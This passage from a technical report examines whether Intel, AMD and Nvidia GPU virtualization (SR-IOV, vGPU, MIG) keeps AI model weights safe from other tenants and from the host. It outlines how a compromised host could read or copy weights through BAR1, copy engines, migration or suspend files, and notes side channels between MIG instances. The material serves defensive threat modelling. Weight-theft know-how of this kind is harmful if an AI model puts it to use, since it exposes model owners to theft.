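Migration support makes the weights easier to steal, although an attacker with that much control could also read them through a BAR. The attacker no longer has to work out where the guest's memory is or how to move a window across it, because the driver already has code for both. Migration also gives an ordinary management tool a reason to hold a complete copy of the weights, which then needs protection in the server's RAM, on the network and on the destination server.

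### Resetting a VF

The host has to reset a VF before giving it to another tenant. Comments in Intel's driver code describe how the PCIe hardware, the GuC and the PF driver do this together:

1. The PCIe hardware alerts the GuC that a VF needs a reset.
2. The GuC notifies the PF driver.
3. The PF driver tells the GuC to begin.
4. The GuC cleans up its own records of the VF and reports back.
5. The PF driver does its share of the cleaning and tells the GuC that the reset is complete.

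The last step erases the weights. Wajdeczko explains that on current Intel GPUs the PF driver is responsible for clearing a VF's memory, and the code overwrites the VF's entire share. Because the PF driver runs on the host, the clearing works even if the VM has crashed.

The driver allows five seconds for the clearing. If the clearing fails or takes too long, the driver marks the reset as failed and does not tell the GuC that the reset is complete. However, if the GPU's engines restart during a VF's reset, the driver cancels the unfinished work and marks every VF as ready. An operator should therefore look for a record that the clearing succeeded rather than rely on the VF's status.

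### What a guest can ask of the PF

When a guest's driver needs information that it cannot get from its own registers or from the GuC, the Linux kernel's *drm/xe/guc* change lets it send a request to the PF driver. The GuC relays the request without interpreting it, so the PF driver has to check the contents.

The first version of this interface is small. In the patch that adds the PF's side, Wajdeczko describes a handshake, in which the two drivers agree on a version, and a query for information about the GPU. A guest cannot use either to request more memory or change the LMTT.

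Even a small interface needs careful code, because the PF driver runs in the host's kernel and can reach every VF's memory. A guest can also affect the PF driver indirectly, for example by causing a reset. The host can set limits on certain kinds of misbehaviour and stop a VF that exceeds them. The VF stays stopped until it is reset.

Guests send far more to the GuC than to the PF driver because the GuC's firmware schedules all of their work. A tenant therefore has to trust this firmware as well as the host's driver.

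### AMD's version

AMD sells its GPU virtualization under the name MxGPU. The host runs a PF driver called GIM, and each guest runs AMD's ordinary data-center GPU driver on its VF. According to AMD's *GIM* page, GIM sets up the VFs, switches the GPU between them, detects and resets any that hang, and handles the handshake with the guest's driver. On Intel GPUs, the GuC does some of the switching between VFs.

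The host divides the GPU by choosing a partition mode. Trifonov and Strumecki describe modes for the MI300X, one of AMD's AI accelerators, that create one, two, four or eight VFs. All the VFs on a GPU are the same size. The MI300X has 192 GB of memory, so eight VFs would get about 24 GB each, enough for a 7 GB model but not a 70 GB one.

Not every release supports these modes. AMD's *GIM 8.0.0.K Release Note*, from April 2025, lists support for only one VF per MI300X, and CloudRift also uses that mode. Each tenant then has a GPU to itself.

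Assigning one VF per GPU is similar to passthrough, except that the tenant does not get the PF. The tenant should therefore have fewer ways to change firmware or settings that affect the next customer, which may reduce the risk from earlier tenants. However, the host's driver stays loaded and keeps control of the GPU while the model runs, so the current tenant has to trust more host software than with passthrough.

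While starting up, AMD's Linux guest driver asks the host driver, GIM, for exclusive use of the GPU. It can also request a reset if the GPU stops responding. GIM has to handle these requests without letting one guest disrupt the others.

AMD's host software also has a command for clearing a VF's memory, but in the April 2025 release it did not clear the memory, according to AMD's list of known issues. An operator whose cleaning script relied on this command could have given the next tenant a GPU that still held the previous tenant's weights, unless a reset or the new guest's driver happened to erase them. Writing a known pattern to the memory, running the command and then checking for the pattern would have revealed the fault.

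### The three tests

The answers below apply to Intel's design. AMD assigns some of the jobs differently, but its PF driver has a similar position.

| Component | Can it read the weights? | Does it set the boundaries? | Does it accept input from tenants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PF driver in the host's kernel | Yes | Yes, by filling in the LMTT | Yes, through relayed requests and resets |
| GuC firmware | Probably, since it controls which VF's work the GPU runs | Partly, by passing each VF the details of its share | Yes, from every guest's driver |
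| Hypervisor, VFIO and QEMU | Yes, through guest RAM and the BARs | Yes, for the server's memory | Yes, as under passthrough |
| Another tenant's driver | Only if a boundary fails | Only inside its own share | Its own tenant controls it |

SR-IOV does not protect the weights from a malicious host. Their protection from other tenants depends on the GPU attributing each request to the right VF and on the PF driver writing the right entries. The PF driver is the most serious addition to the trusted computing base because it meets all three tests.

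### Why SR-IOV and vGPU are not rivals

On recent Nvidia GPUs, Nvidia's vGPU uses SR-IOV. *vfio/nvidia-vgpu* (Wang, 2025), documentation that Nvidia proposed for the Linux kernel, explains that Nvidia builds each vGPU on top of a VF. Comparisons of GPU virtualization often list SR-IOV and vGPU as alternatives, perhaps because older Nvidia GPUs could run vGPUs without VFs.

Nvidia's procedure also shows that creating a VF does not divide the memory. The administrator first creates the VFs by writing to sriov_numvfs, as on an Intel GPU. Each VF now has a requester ID and BARs, but a VM can't use it yet. The administrator then chooses a vGPU type for the VF, and Nvidia's host software allocates the GPU memory when it creates the vGPU. On an RTX 6000 Ada, the same VF could become a vGPU with 1 GB of memory or one with all 48 GB.

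MIG can also use VFs. Trifonov and Strumecki create a MIG partition, find the VF that goes with it, choose a vGPU type and attach the VF to the VM. In their setup, the VM's GPU is a VF, a vGPU and a MIG partition.

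## What can Nvidia's vGPU Manager see and do?

On a recent Nvidia GPU, a vGPU consists of a VF and a share of GPU memory that Nvidia's host software, the vGPU Manager, allocates to it. Like Intel's PF driver, the vGPU Manager decides which memory each VM gets and keeps control of the GPU while the VMs run. With this control, it can read any tenant's weights.

According to Cozystack's guide for cloud platform operators, *NVIDIA vGPU for Virtual Machines*, passthrough needs only the open-source vfio-pci driver on the host. A vGPU needs a host package that comes with an Nvidia subscription and that customers may not redistribute. It also needs a license server that the guests can reach, so a model's owner who wants to cut a guest off from the network still has to leave a route open to that server.

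### From creation to release

Before any VM starts, the host driver boots the GSP in a mode that supports vGPUs. The GSP's firmware contains the Resource Manager, the part of Nvidia's driver that allocates the GPU's memory and other resources.

The operator creates the VFs and picks a type for each one. The type sets the VF's GPU memory, along with display settings that matter for remote desktops. A file on the host defines the types, and the host driver uploads the definitions to the GSP. Wang's 2025 kernel document lists types in ten sizes for the 48 GB RTX 6000 Ada. Four VMs could each have the 12 GB type, which would hold a 7 GB model and leave about 5 GB for its working state.

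Next the host builds the vGPU. The patch titles in *Introduce NVIDIA GPU Virtualization (vGPU) Support* (Wang, 2024), Nvidia's first proposal to add vGPUs to the Linux kernel, give the order:

1. Allocate the vGPU's share of GPU memory.
2. Allocate its channels, the queues through which a driver gives work to the GPU.
3. Allocate a further piece of memory, the management heap, and map it.
4. Create a client for the vGPU in the GSP's Resource Manager.
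5. Boot the vGPU.
6. Open a channel for messages between the host and the vGPU's management code.

QEMU then opens the VF through VFIO and the VM boots. Nvidia's driver in the guest finds a device that looks like a GPU with 12 GB of memory, and the serving program loads the weights as it would on a whole GPU.

The vGPU keeps exclusive use of its share of GPU memory until the operator destroys the vGPU. An idle model still occupies that full share, and its weights stay in memory.

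The operator releases the share by stopping the VM, so that QEMU closes the device, and then setting the VF's type to zero. Wang's document lists functions for allocating and freeing GPU memory but no separate function for clearing it. The host could overwrite the memory with the GPU's copy engine, and Nvidia's software may well do so. The pattern test that would have detected AMD's faulty command also works here, with a second vGPU created in the same memory.

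### Ordinary work bypasses the host

Once the vGPU is running, most of its work passes directly between the guest and the GPU. The guest's driver puts commands in a channel and notifies the GPU by writing to the VF's BAR. The GPU fetches the commands and any data from guest RAM, and the IOMMU translates those requests using that VM's tables. Because host software doesn't handle each command, vGPUs can run nearly as fast as whole GPUs.

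The management path runs through the host and the GSP. The host starts and stops vGPUs, allocates their resources and receives error reports. It also gives the GSP information about the server. In one patch for the new Linux driver, Wang explains that the GSP needs the locations of the VFs' BARs to determine how to signal events to the VFs.

A host driver outside the direct path never handles a tenant's commands, but it can still read the memory those commands use. A benchmark showing that a vGPU runs at nearly the speed of a whole GPU is therefore evidence that the host is outside that path, but not that it can't read the weights.

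### The older design put more software in between

Older Nvidia GPUs had no VFs to give to VMs. Linux supported these GPUs through *mediated devices*, which a host driver creates in software from one physical device. The driver emulated some of the GPU's registers and gave the guest direct access to others, so the guest saw a complete PCIe device.

This matters most for DMA. All the vGPUs shared the physical GPU's requester ID, so the IOMMU couldn't distinguish one tenant's requests from another's. Nvidia's host driver had to set up the GPU's own page tables so that each vGPU reached only its own VM's RAM. A mistake in those tables could have let one tenant's GPU programs read another tenant's RAM, and the IOMMU would have allowed it. With VFs, the IOMMU can block such a request.

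Ubuntu's *GPU virtualisation with QEMU/KVM* shows what the host had to load for the older design. The module connecting Nvidia's driver to VFIO took up about 53 KB, compared with about 35 MB for the main Nvidia driver underneath it, which served every VM on the GPU.

Intel also had a mediated design but has abandoned it. In a notice quoted on ArchWiki, the Arch Linux documentation site, Intel says that the project has "known security escapes" and that it will not fix further bugs. Intel's newer GPUs use SR-IOV instead. The flaws in Intel's code do not show that Nvidia's had the same ones, but both designs relied on host software for separation that VFs move partly into hardware.

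Nvidia's Ampere GPUs had VFs, but Nvidia's software at first created a mediated device on top of each one. A newer Linux interface, which OpenStack's *Enable VFIO devices with kernel variant drivers* dates to Linux 5.16, removes this extra layer. It relies on *variant drivers*, versions of the VFIO driver with added functions for one kind of device. In the design that Nvidia presented at KVM Forum (2025), a variant driver manages each VF and handles type selection, creation, removal and live migration.

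The new interface narrows what a guest can attack, but a host driver still allocates the GPU's memory.

### What the host needs to be able to do

Wang's document divides the host software into two parts. The vGPU VFIO driver manages individual vGPUs, and a *core driver* underneath it controls the physical GPU. The document lists the functions any core driver must provide for vGPUs to work, four of which are relevant to the weights. In the table below, the first column comes from the document, and the other two are inferences from how the functions work.

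| Function the core driver must provide | A legitimate use | What a malicious host could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocate GPU memory, at a fixed position if necessary | Reserving a tenant's share | Learn where the weights are, or give an accomplice's vGPU the same memory |
| Map GPU memory into BAR1, with a chosen starting point and size | Exchanging messages through the management heap | Read the weights with the CPU |
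| Submit work to the GPU's copy engines | Clearing memory | Copy the weights into the server's RAM |
| Issue control commands to the GSP | Creating and removing vGPUs | Stop or reconfigure a vGPU |

Suppose Alice's vGPU occupies the memory from 12 GB to 24 GB on an RTX 6000 Ada. The host driver has a record of this range because it made the allocation. An attacker who controls the host's kernel can have the driver map the range into BAR1 and read it like ordinary memory. CPU reads across PCIe are slow, so the attacker would probably use the copy engine instead. At 25 GB/s, a realistic speed for this card's PCIe 4.0 link, the copy engine could move all 12 GB into the host's RAM in about half a second. As with Intel's driver, the attacker wouldn't have to pause the VM.

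The control commands are the least certain of the four, because the Resource Manager accepts many kinds of command and the document does not list which ones affect a running vGPU. An attacker could steal the weights without them, using either BAR1 or the copy engine.

We can infer from Wang's document that a compromised host could read tenants' data, but the document doesn't state this or say that the host reads the data. The inference would be wrong if the GPU blocked the host from mapping or copying a region once it was assigned to a vGPU, or if the memory held only encrypted data, but the document describes neither protection. It requires the core driver to map GPU memory at positions that the VFIO driver specifies, and it mentions only the host's own software and firmware as enforcing the boundaries. Confidential computing adds protections of this kind on some GPUs, but an ordinary vGPU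 doesn't have them.

Operators would have trouble noticing such a copy. According to Nvidia's overview of vGPU, its Data Center GPU Manager, the usual tool for monitoring GPU servers, does not work on hosts that run the vGPU Manager, and users should expect missing or zero readings. A few seconds of extra copy-engine work could easily go unrecorded. The tenant might see a brief slowdown, but another tenant's work could equally cause one.

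The host software can also change while a VM is running. Wang says the VFIO driver supports a "warm update", which lets an operator replace the driver without the usual full restart. A customer who checks the driver version at the start of a rental needs to know whether the provider can replace it later.

### Live migration copies the weights

The Nvidia overview lists two features that save a vGPU's state. Live migration pauses the VM for only seconds, and suspend-resume saves the VM so that the operator can restart it later.

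Neither feature could work without copying the contents of GPU memory. The VM's move is invisible to the serving program, which keeps using the same addresses for its weights and won't load the file again. The host therefore has to read the weights from the old GPU and write them to the new one, which supports the inference that the host can read a running vGPU's memory. That inference could be wrong only if the GPU encrypted the data before the host received it.

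The length of the pause fits this account. A 100-gigabit network carries 12.5 GB/s, so sending 48 GB of GPU memory would take nearly four seconds.

Nvidia's overview does not describe what the saved state contains or whether it is encrypted in transit. Nvidia's *Features* page says migration moves a VM with a short pause and doesn't mention encryption either. Encryption depends largely on the hypervisor, which carries the data. QEMU, for example, can send a migration over an encrypted connection if the operator sets one up. That stops someone on the network from reading the weights, but both servers still handle them unencrypted.

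Suspending a VM is riskier because the hypervisor may save the VM's state to a file on disk. That file is outside the guest, so the guest's disk encryption doesn't cover it. It contains the guest's RAM, which may include the key to the encrypted weights. Backups can copy the file to more places, and it may remain after the VM has restarted.

Suspending a VM may be the easiest way for a dishonest administrator to steal a model's weights. The administrator runs an ordinary command and copies the saved state, without modifying the driver or knowing where the GPU keeps its data. Nvidia doesn't publish the format of the saved state, so the administrator would still have to find the weights in it. They would be easier to find because they take up most of the file and have a predictable layout.

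Migration also increases the number of machines a customer has to trust. If a cluster can move a VM to any of 50 servers, an intruder needs control of only one of them and some way to get the VM moved there. Migration for maintenance or load balancing might move it without further action by the intruder. A customer can reduce this risk by asking the provider to keep the VM on one server and disable both features. The host can still read GPU memory, but no routine operation copies it.

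Moving this much state is also difficult to get right. According to Nvidia's list of known issues, updated on 18 November 2026, deep learning programs may fail with memory errors after a migration on releases 20.0 to 20.2 of the vGPU software. The list also includes an issue in which VMs may crash after migrating. It doesn't connect these reliability failures to leaks between tenants, but they show that a migrated vGPU depends on software rebuilding its memory correctly on the new server.

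### Time-slicing and the boundaries between tenants

In the most common form of vGPU, which Nvidia calls *time-slicing*, VMs take short turns using the GPU's compute units and other engines. With MIG, an operator can instead give each VM its own compute units, or have several VMs take turns within one MIG partition.

Nvidia offers three policies for dividing GPU time. *Best effort* lets a VM use time that the others leave idle. *Equal share* divides the time equally among the running vGPUs. *Fixed share* gives each vGPU a set portion based on its type and leaves any unused part idle. If Alice has one of four possible 12 GB vGPUs and nobody else is using the GPU, she gets all of its time under the first two policies and a quarter under the third.

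The scheduling policy affects how much tenants can learn about each other. Neither best effort nor fixed share lets Alice read Bob's weights, but with best effort her programs run slower when his are busier, which gives her a rough measure of his activity. Fixed share removes most of that signal but leaves more of the GPU idle.

The scheduler switches only the compute units and engines between users. Everyone's weights stay in GPU memory, so Bob's model is in the same memory chips while Alice's program runs. Keeping her out of Bob's model depends not on the scheduler but on address translation, which has to be correct for every access she makes.

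Nvidia describes time-sliced vGPUs as having "strong hardware memory and fault isolation" and recommends them where customers don't need strict isolation of computing performance. It doesn't explain the hardware in as much detail as Intel's public driver code does, but one of the 2024 patches gets the segment size of a unit called the VMMU from the GSP firmware. The VMMU seems to be Nvidia's counterpart to Intel's LMTT, a second layer of translation that confines each VF to its own share of GPU memory.

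If so, the hardware checks each access, and software decides which accesses to allow. Most of the boundaries between vGPUs work the same way.

| What tenants might reach | What separates them in hardware | What software has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Each other's GPU memory | Address translation in the GPU | The host and the GSP must give each vGPU different memory and delete old translations |
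| Each other's RAM | The IOMMU, using the VF's requester ID | The hypervisor must fill in the tables correctly |
| Data left in registers and fast on-chip memory | The GPU saves and restores state when it switches | Firmware must include everything that could hold a tenant's data |
| Cache and memory bandwidth | Nothing dedicated to each vGPU | Software can limit some interference but can't give a tenant its own cache |
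| Weights left in released memory | Nothing, unless a reset clears it | The host or the next guest's driver must overwrite it |

The third row is the hardest for an outsider to check. Programs keep large amounts of temporary data in registers and on-chip memory, and if the switch between tenants doesn't clear all of it, the next tenant's program might find some. AMD built an optional feature to clear these areas between jobs, which suggests that GPUs don't always do so by default. Nvidia's overview doesn't describe how its own switch works. Such a leak would reveal fragments of weights or users' data rather than a whole model, though an attacker could collect fragments over many switches.

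Nvidia lists dedicated cache and bandwidth as an advantage of MIG-backed vGPUs, which implies that tenants share both when they take turns on the whole GPU.

"Hardware isolation" fairly describes how the GPU checks a tenant's memory accesses, but those checks depend on the vGPU Manager and the GSP firmware, which both handle requests that originate with tenants. Nvidia has repeatedly fixed vulnerabilities in the vGPU Manager, and one that let a guest change an allocation would defeat the isolation even if the hardware checks worked correctly.

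### The open-source rewrite

Nvidia is adding vGPU support to Nova, the new Linux driver for its GPUs. The Linux kernel documentation page *nova NVIDIA GPU drivers* describes nova-core, a base driver that other drivers build on, including one for managing vGPUs.

The 2024 proposal was built on Nouveau, an older open-source driver. It added about 3,700 lines to the kernel and could start a single VM with a simple graphics workload on an L40 GPU. In reply, Gunthorpe (2024) questioned the need for a separate manager component. He thought the host's variant driver should reserve resources on the physical function when a program opens the VFIO device. The host would then do very little for vGPUs when no VM was using one.

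In December 2025, Wang's *vGPU Upstream Plan* divided the work on Nova into three stages: booting the GSP with vGPU support, starting a vGPU, and booting VMs. The plan lists GPU memory management, BAR1 mapping, GSP control commands and copy-engine work among the missing parts. The kernel document describes the same four powers, so the rewrite keeps them.

Part of the first stage is now in the kernel. Krummrich (2026), who maintains the branch that collects these changes, accepted a series of six patches on 23 July 2026. According to the *History log of /linux/drivers/gpu/nova-core/vgpu.rs*, Linus Torvalds merged them on 21 August for Linux 7.3. The patches do three main things:

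- Nova reads the vGPU setting from the GPU's security processor and counts the available VFs. If it can't read them, it treats vGPU support as off and starts the GPU normally.
- It tells the GSP to start in SR-IOV mode.
- It reserves a larger protected area of GPU memory for the GSP's firmware, which needs more room when it manages vGPUs.

In the introduction to the patch series, *gpu: nova-core: boot GSP with vGPU enabled*, Wang (2026) explains that the patches let developers test the GSP's start-up and upload vGPU types while other parts of the driver are unfinished. The patches don't create vGPUs. The wider set of Nova changes merged at the same time also needed a development version of the firmware that Linux's standard firmware collection did not yet include.

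Nvidia has since posted 13 more patches, which add a vGPU manager and a VFIO variant driver. Open Source For You's *NVIDIA Adds vGPU Support to Open-Source Nova Driver* reports that the patches support Linux and Windows guests and will focus at first on workstation and data-center GPUs. Maldonado (2026), in *NVIDIA sube su vGPU a Nova y el kernel lo verá por entregas*, expects part of this work in Linux 7.5 and the rest no earlier than 7.6.

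For now, operators have to use Nvidia's own package. Nvidia lists a known issue in which nova-core prevents the vGPU Manager from starting on Ubuntu 26.04. Two drivers can't control the same physical GPU, so nova-core probably claims it first.

The finished rewrite should make the host's part of the trusted computing base smaller and easier to inspect. Wang describes the goal for cloud providers as a minimal set of drivers containing only what vGPUs need. Anyone can read the source code, and operators can build the driver from it without the features they don't use. Nova is also written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many of the memory errors attackers exploit in older drivers, but not logic errors such as allocating the same GPU memory to two tenants.

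These improvements help most against the second adversary, a tenant who looks for a bug in the host's driver. But a malicious operator can still add a few lines to the open-source code to copy a vGPU's memory, and the customer can't detect this on an ordinary VM. The rewrite also doesn't change the GSP firmware. Nvidia signs that firmware but doesn't publish its source, so outsiders will be able to check how the host requests memory for a vGPU but not how the GSP carries out the request.

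## What does Multi-Instance GPU separate in hardware, and what stays shared?

VMs with time-sliced vGPUs share the GPU's compute units, cache and memory bandwidth. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides these and the memory among tenants, so several can run at the same time on different parts of the chip. Nvidia introduced MIG on the A100 in 2020 and now offers it on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs.

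### How the chip divides

An Nvidia GPU does its calculations in streaming multiprocessors (SMs), of which an H100 has 132. When an SM needs data, it sends a request over an on-chip network called the crossbar to the L2 cache, a small, fast store that normally serves the whole chip. If the cache doesn't hold the data, a memory controller fetches it from GPU memory.

Nvidia's *Concepts*, a chapter of its MIG guide, describes eight memory slices and seven compute slices. Each memory slice has about an eighth of the GPU's memory and bandwidth, plus the cache and memory controllers that serve it. Each compute slice has about a seventh of the SMs. The A100 has seven compute slices because MIG assigns SMs in large blocks, and *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) counts seven such blocks on that chip.

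A *GPU instance* combines some memory slices with some compute slices and has its own copy engines. According to *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026), it also has its own crossbar ports and memory channels. When Alice's program reads a model's weights, the request goes from her SMs through her ports to her part of the cache and, if necessary, on to her part of the memory. Bob's requests take a different route. Measurements on a GH200 in *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) fit this description, with each instance's share of the GPU's memory bandwidth matching its share of the memory.

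An administrator can divide a GPU instance further into *compute instances*. These have their own SMs but share the GPU instance's memory and copy engines, so only the ordinary GPU page tables keep their programs out of each other's memory. Programs in different compute instances can also share GPU memory directly through CUDA IPC, which doesn't work between GPU instances. Tenants who distrust each other therefore need separate GPU instances.

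### Dividing one 80 GB GPU

An administrator has to choose from a list of profiles and can't combine slices freely. The profile name 2g.20gb means two compute slices and 20 GB of memory. The layout below uses the H100 profiles in Nvidia's *Supported MIG Profiles* and the model sizes worked out earlier.

| Tenant | Profile | Share of SMs | Share of memory and cache | Copy engines | A model that fits |
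|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 4g.40gb | 4/7 | 4/8 | 4 | 70 billion parameters at 4 bits (35 GB) |
| Bob | 2g.20gb | 2/7 | 2/8 | 2 | 7 billion parameters at 16 bits (14 GB) |
| Carol | 1g.10gb | 1/7 | 1/8 | 1 | 7 billion parameters at 8 bits (7 GB) |
| Nobody | None | 0 | 1/8 | 1 | None |

The last 10 GB goes to waste because no compute slice is left to pair with it. *MIG Partitioning, Placement Geometry, and Stranded Capacity* (Denneman, 2026) attributes this kind of waste to the mismatch between seven compute slices and eight memory slices. If Alice took a 3g.40gb instance, she would keep her 40 GB and free a compute slice for another 1g.10gb tenant.

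Dividing the GPU into seven equal instances also wastes capacity. *C2CServe* (2026), a paper on serving language models from MIG instances, reports that the GH200's GPU has 132 SMs and that seven small instances get 16 each, which leaves 20 idle.

The 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits takes 70 GB and fits only the 7g.80gb profile, which is the whole H100. The newer B200 can hold one 4g.90gb and one 3g.90gb instance, so two tenants could each serve a 70 GB model with 20 GB to spare. According to Nvidia's *Blackwell Architecture vGPU Types*, each half of a B300 has 135 GB, enough for the 229-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, which takes about 115 GB.

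A model generally has to fit in one instance. AWS tells customers to use whole GPUs to spread a model over several devices. If a model doesn't fit, some of its weights can stay in the server's RAM and be fetched as needed, which is one of the options *C2CServe* lists. In an ordinary VM, the hypervisor can then read those weights for as long as the model runs.

### Who creates and changes instances

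MIG is part of Nvidia's GPU driver. The administrator turns on MIG mode and then creates instances with nvidia-smi, Nvidia's command-line tool. According to Nvidia's *Deployment Considerations*, turning the mode on or off requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN, a Linux permission that gives a program much of an administrator's power. Creating and destroying instances also requires administrator rights by default, but an administrator can delegate this to ordinary users, who can then change the boundaries between tenants.

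Operators may change the boundaries between instances often. In an example from *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025), the operator destroys an idle 3g instance and uses its slices for a 2g and a 1g instance, leaving the neighboring 4g instance unchanged. Nvidia suggests running seven instances by day for light inference and combining them at night for training. Each change can pass GPU memory from one tenant to another. Nvidia's *Host MIG Provisioning* doesn't include a separate step for clearing that memory. The driver may clear it, and the pattern test that would have exposed AMD's faulty command could show whether it does.

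In Kubernetes, which runs containers across a cluster of servers, an administrator can change a GPU's partition layout by editing a label on its server. Nvidia's *GPU Operator with MIG* explains that a program called MIG Manager then stops all GPU jobs on that server and repartitions the GPU. A person or script that can edit this label can therefore shut down every tenant's model on the server without direct access to it.

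MIG does not stop the host's driver from reading an instance's memory. In *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) added a function to Nvidia's official driver that copied GPU memory to the server's RAM. After they allocated and mapped some GPU memory in the normal way, the driver's copy routine accepted any physical address on the GPU. This appears to be the attack that Jain and colleagues call TunnelS, although Zhang and colleagues built the function to study the GPU's page tables, not to steal models. Even if MIG restricted every copy engine to its own instance's memory, a malicious driver could have Alice's copy engines copy her weights.

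The host could also use BAR1, the window through which the CPU reads GPU memory. A sample printout in Nvidia's host guide shows an A100 instance with 9,984 MiB of memory and a 16,383 MiB share of BAR1, so the window is large enough to expose all of the instance's memory at once. MIG keeps Bob from reading Alice's weights, but the administrator who set up the instances can still read both tenants' memory.

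### Handing out instances in containers or VMs

The hardware partition is the same however the operator hands it out, but the software around it differs.

A *container* is a group of processes that the host's kernel restricts to certain files, devices and network connections. Containers don't have their own kernels, so if Alice and Bob each get an instance in their own container, they share the host's kernel and a single Nvidia driver, which writes the GPU page tables for both. The kernel controls which container can open each instance's device files. Every container can send requests to the kernel and the driver, and a flaw in either could expose both tenants' weights.

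On some servers, containers are the strongest separation available between tenants of one GPU. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reports that Nvidia doesn't support vGPUs on Arm processors, so they can't be used on the GH200, which pairs an Arm CPU with a Hopper GPU.

With a *MIG-backed vGPU*, each tenant gets a VM with its own kernel and Nvidia driver. An attacker who takes over one tenant's driver controls only that tenant's VM. But the vGPU Manager must run on the host with the same powers as before, and all the tenants depend on it. An administrator with root access to the host creates the GPU instances, except on VMware vSphere, which creates them automatically. A guest can rearrange the compute instances inside its own GPU instance, but it can't enlarge the GPU instance, and any compute instances it adds disappear when the VM restarts.

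On the largest Blackwell GPUs, operators who want to divide a GPU among VMs have to use MIG, because the only time-sliced vGPU that Nvidia lists for the B200 and the B300 takes the whole GPU. MIG-backed vGPUs can still migrate between servers if the destination has a matching instance, according to Nvidia's *MIG-Backed vGPU*, so the host can have a routine reason to copy the weights.

An operator can also give one VM the whole GPU by passthrough and let that VM divide it. Nvidia's *Virtualization* says a Linux guest can then use the same MIG tools and profiles as a server without virtualization. Passthrough needs no vGPU Manager on the host. This suits a company that wants to divide a rented GPU among its own teams. If the company sells the instances to customers in containers, those customers share the VM's kernel and driver and must also trust the hypervisor. A customer who broke out of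 a container could reach every customer's weights in that VM, but would need to exploit another flaw to reach the rest of the server.

On Ampere GPUs, MIG mode persists across reboots, so a VM that is given the whole GPU can also leave this setting changed for the next customer.

The RTX PRO 6000 and RTX PRO 4500 Blackwell Server Edition cards introduced another mode, the *time-sliced MIG-backed vGPU*, which puts several VMs in one GPU instance. The RTX PRO 6000 has 96 GB of memory and supports up to four instances. Each instance can hold up to three 8 GB vGPUs for AI and other computing work, for a total of 12 VMs per card. Nvidia's announcement of vGPU 19.0 gives a limit of 48 VMs, but they would average 2 GB each, which is enough for an office desktop but not for a 7 GB model. That model would fit in an 8 GB vGPU, with 1 GB left for its working state.

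VMs in the same instance take turns on its SMs and share its cache and memory bandwidth. Nvidia describes the separation inside an instance as similar to ordinary time-slicing, with hardware isolation only between instances. A customer who buys a "MIG-backed" vGPU on one of these cards may therefore still share an instance with other VMs. On the RTX PRO 6000, the 24 GB DC-1-24C type fills a quarter-card instance, so no other VM can share it.

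| Arrangement | Software that all the tenants share | Hardware that tenants in one instance share | Who sets the boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containers on the server | The host's kernel and Nvidia driver | Nothing, with one tenant per instance | The host's administrator |
| MIG-backed vGPUs | The hypervisor and vGPU Manager | Nothing, with one tenant per instance | The host's administrator |
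| One VM that divides its GPU | The guest's kernel and Nvidia driver | Nothing, with one tenant per instance | The VM's administrator |
| Time-sliced MIG-backed vGPUs | The hypervisor and vGPU Manager | SMs, cache and memory bandwidth | The host's administrator |

### What the instances still share

Nvidia says in its MIG guide, as quoted by Zhang and colleagues, that each instance has "separate and isolated paths through the entire memory system". Researchers have since found that all instances on a GPU share several components, including some on those paths.

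- *The last-level TLB.* A translation lookaside buffer (TLB) stores recent address translations so that the GPU doesn't have to look them up in its page tables each time. Zhang and colleagues found that on Ampere GPUs, MIG leaves the last level of these buffers undivided. *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (2024), which has co-authors at Nvidia, also treats this buffer as shared and proposes a way to reduce the resulting slowdowns. Nvidia says that it has mitigated the side channel on Hopper.
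- *Memory barriers.* A barrier makes the GPU finish certain memory operations before it starts others. On the H100 and H200, Gu, Levine and colleagues found that a barrier in one instance slows certain reads in another, even though the instances have separate caches. Simply launching a program on these GPUs triggers barriers. Nvidia told the researchers that Blackwell GPUs have stronger isolation, which weakens the effect.
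- *The link to the server.* All the instances use the same PCIe connection. On the GH200, they share the chip-to-chip link instead. The smallest instance reached only 13% of the link's full speed when copying data to the GPU and 14% when copying it back, and larger instances were no faster. The hardware limits how fast each instance can copy, but it doesn't give any of them a separate link.
- *Page-migration counters.* The GH200 counts how often the GPU uses data in the server's RAM, so that the driver can move busy pages into GPU memory. Nazaraliyev and colleagues found 256 of these counters, which MIG doesn't divide. Tenants in containers also share the part of the driver that carries out the moves, so one tenant's activity can delay another's.
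- *Power measurement.* *On the Partitioning of GPU Power among Multi-Instances* (2025) had to estimate how much power each instance used, because the GPU measures only the total.

The GSP presumably belongs on this list too, since it manages the GPU as a whole.

Some of these components are more exposed in containers than in VMs. For example, the page-migration results depend partly on two tenants sharing a driver, whereas tenants in separate VMs would each have their own guest driver. But tenants in separate VMs still share hardware, and Jin, Guo and Zhang demonstrated leaks between VMs through the TLBs of virtualized Nvidia GPUs.

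### Fault isolation, performance isolation and secrecy

Nvidia promises "guaranteed QoS and fault isolation" for each instance. Quality of service (QoS) means that a tenant gets a predictable amount of computing power and bandwidth, and fault isolation means that a crash in one instance doesn't stop work in another. Neither guarantee rules out information leaking between instances.

Nvidia's *Concepts* chapter compares MIG with the Multi-Process Service (MPS), which lets several programs run on an undivided GPU at once. According to Nvidia, both provide memory protection, which stops Bob from reading Alice's weights, but only MIG guarantees memory bandwidth and contains errors. MIG's advantages in this comparison therefore concern speed and reliability rather than confidentiality. Zhang and colleagues dispute that MPS separates programs' address spaces, though their claim may reflect the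 behaviour of older GPUs, and they warn against using MPS between tenants who distrust each other.

Performance isolation helps secrecy because it reduces the slowdowns from which a tenant could infer that a neighbour is busy. But secrecy requires stricter isolation, because a spy can repeat a measurement thousands of times to find a pattern in delays too small for customers to notice. Gu, Levine and colleagues describe the effect of barriers on other instances as subtle. It would be unlikely to breach a service guarantee, but it revealed when a neighbour was launching work on the GPU.

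The performance guarantee is also incomplete, because instances share the last-level TLB. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, a program that used scattered pieces of memory took 8.11 seconds instead of 6.34, or 28% longer, when a program in another instance kept filling the TLB. They had to construct this case because most programs rarely need the last-level TLB.

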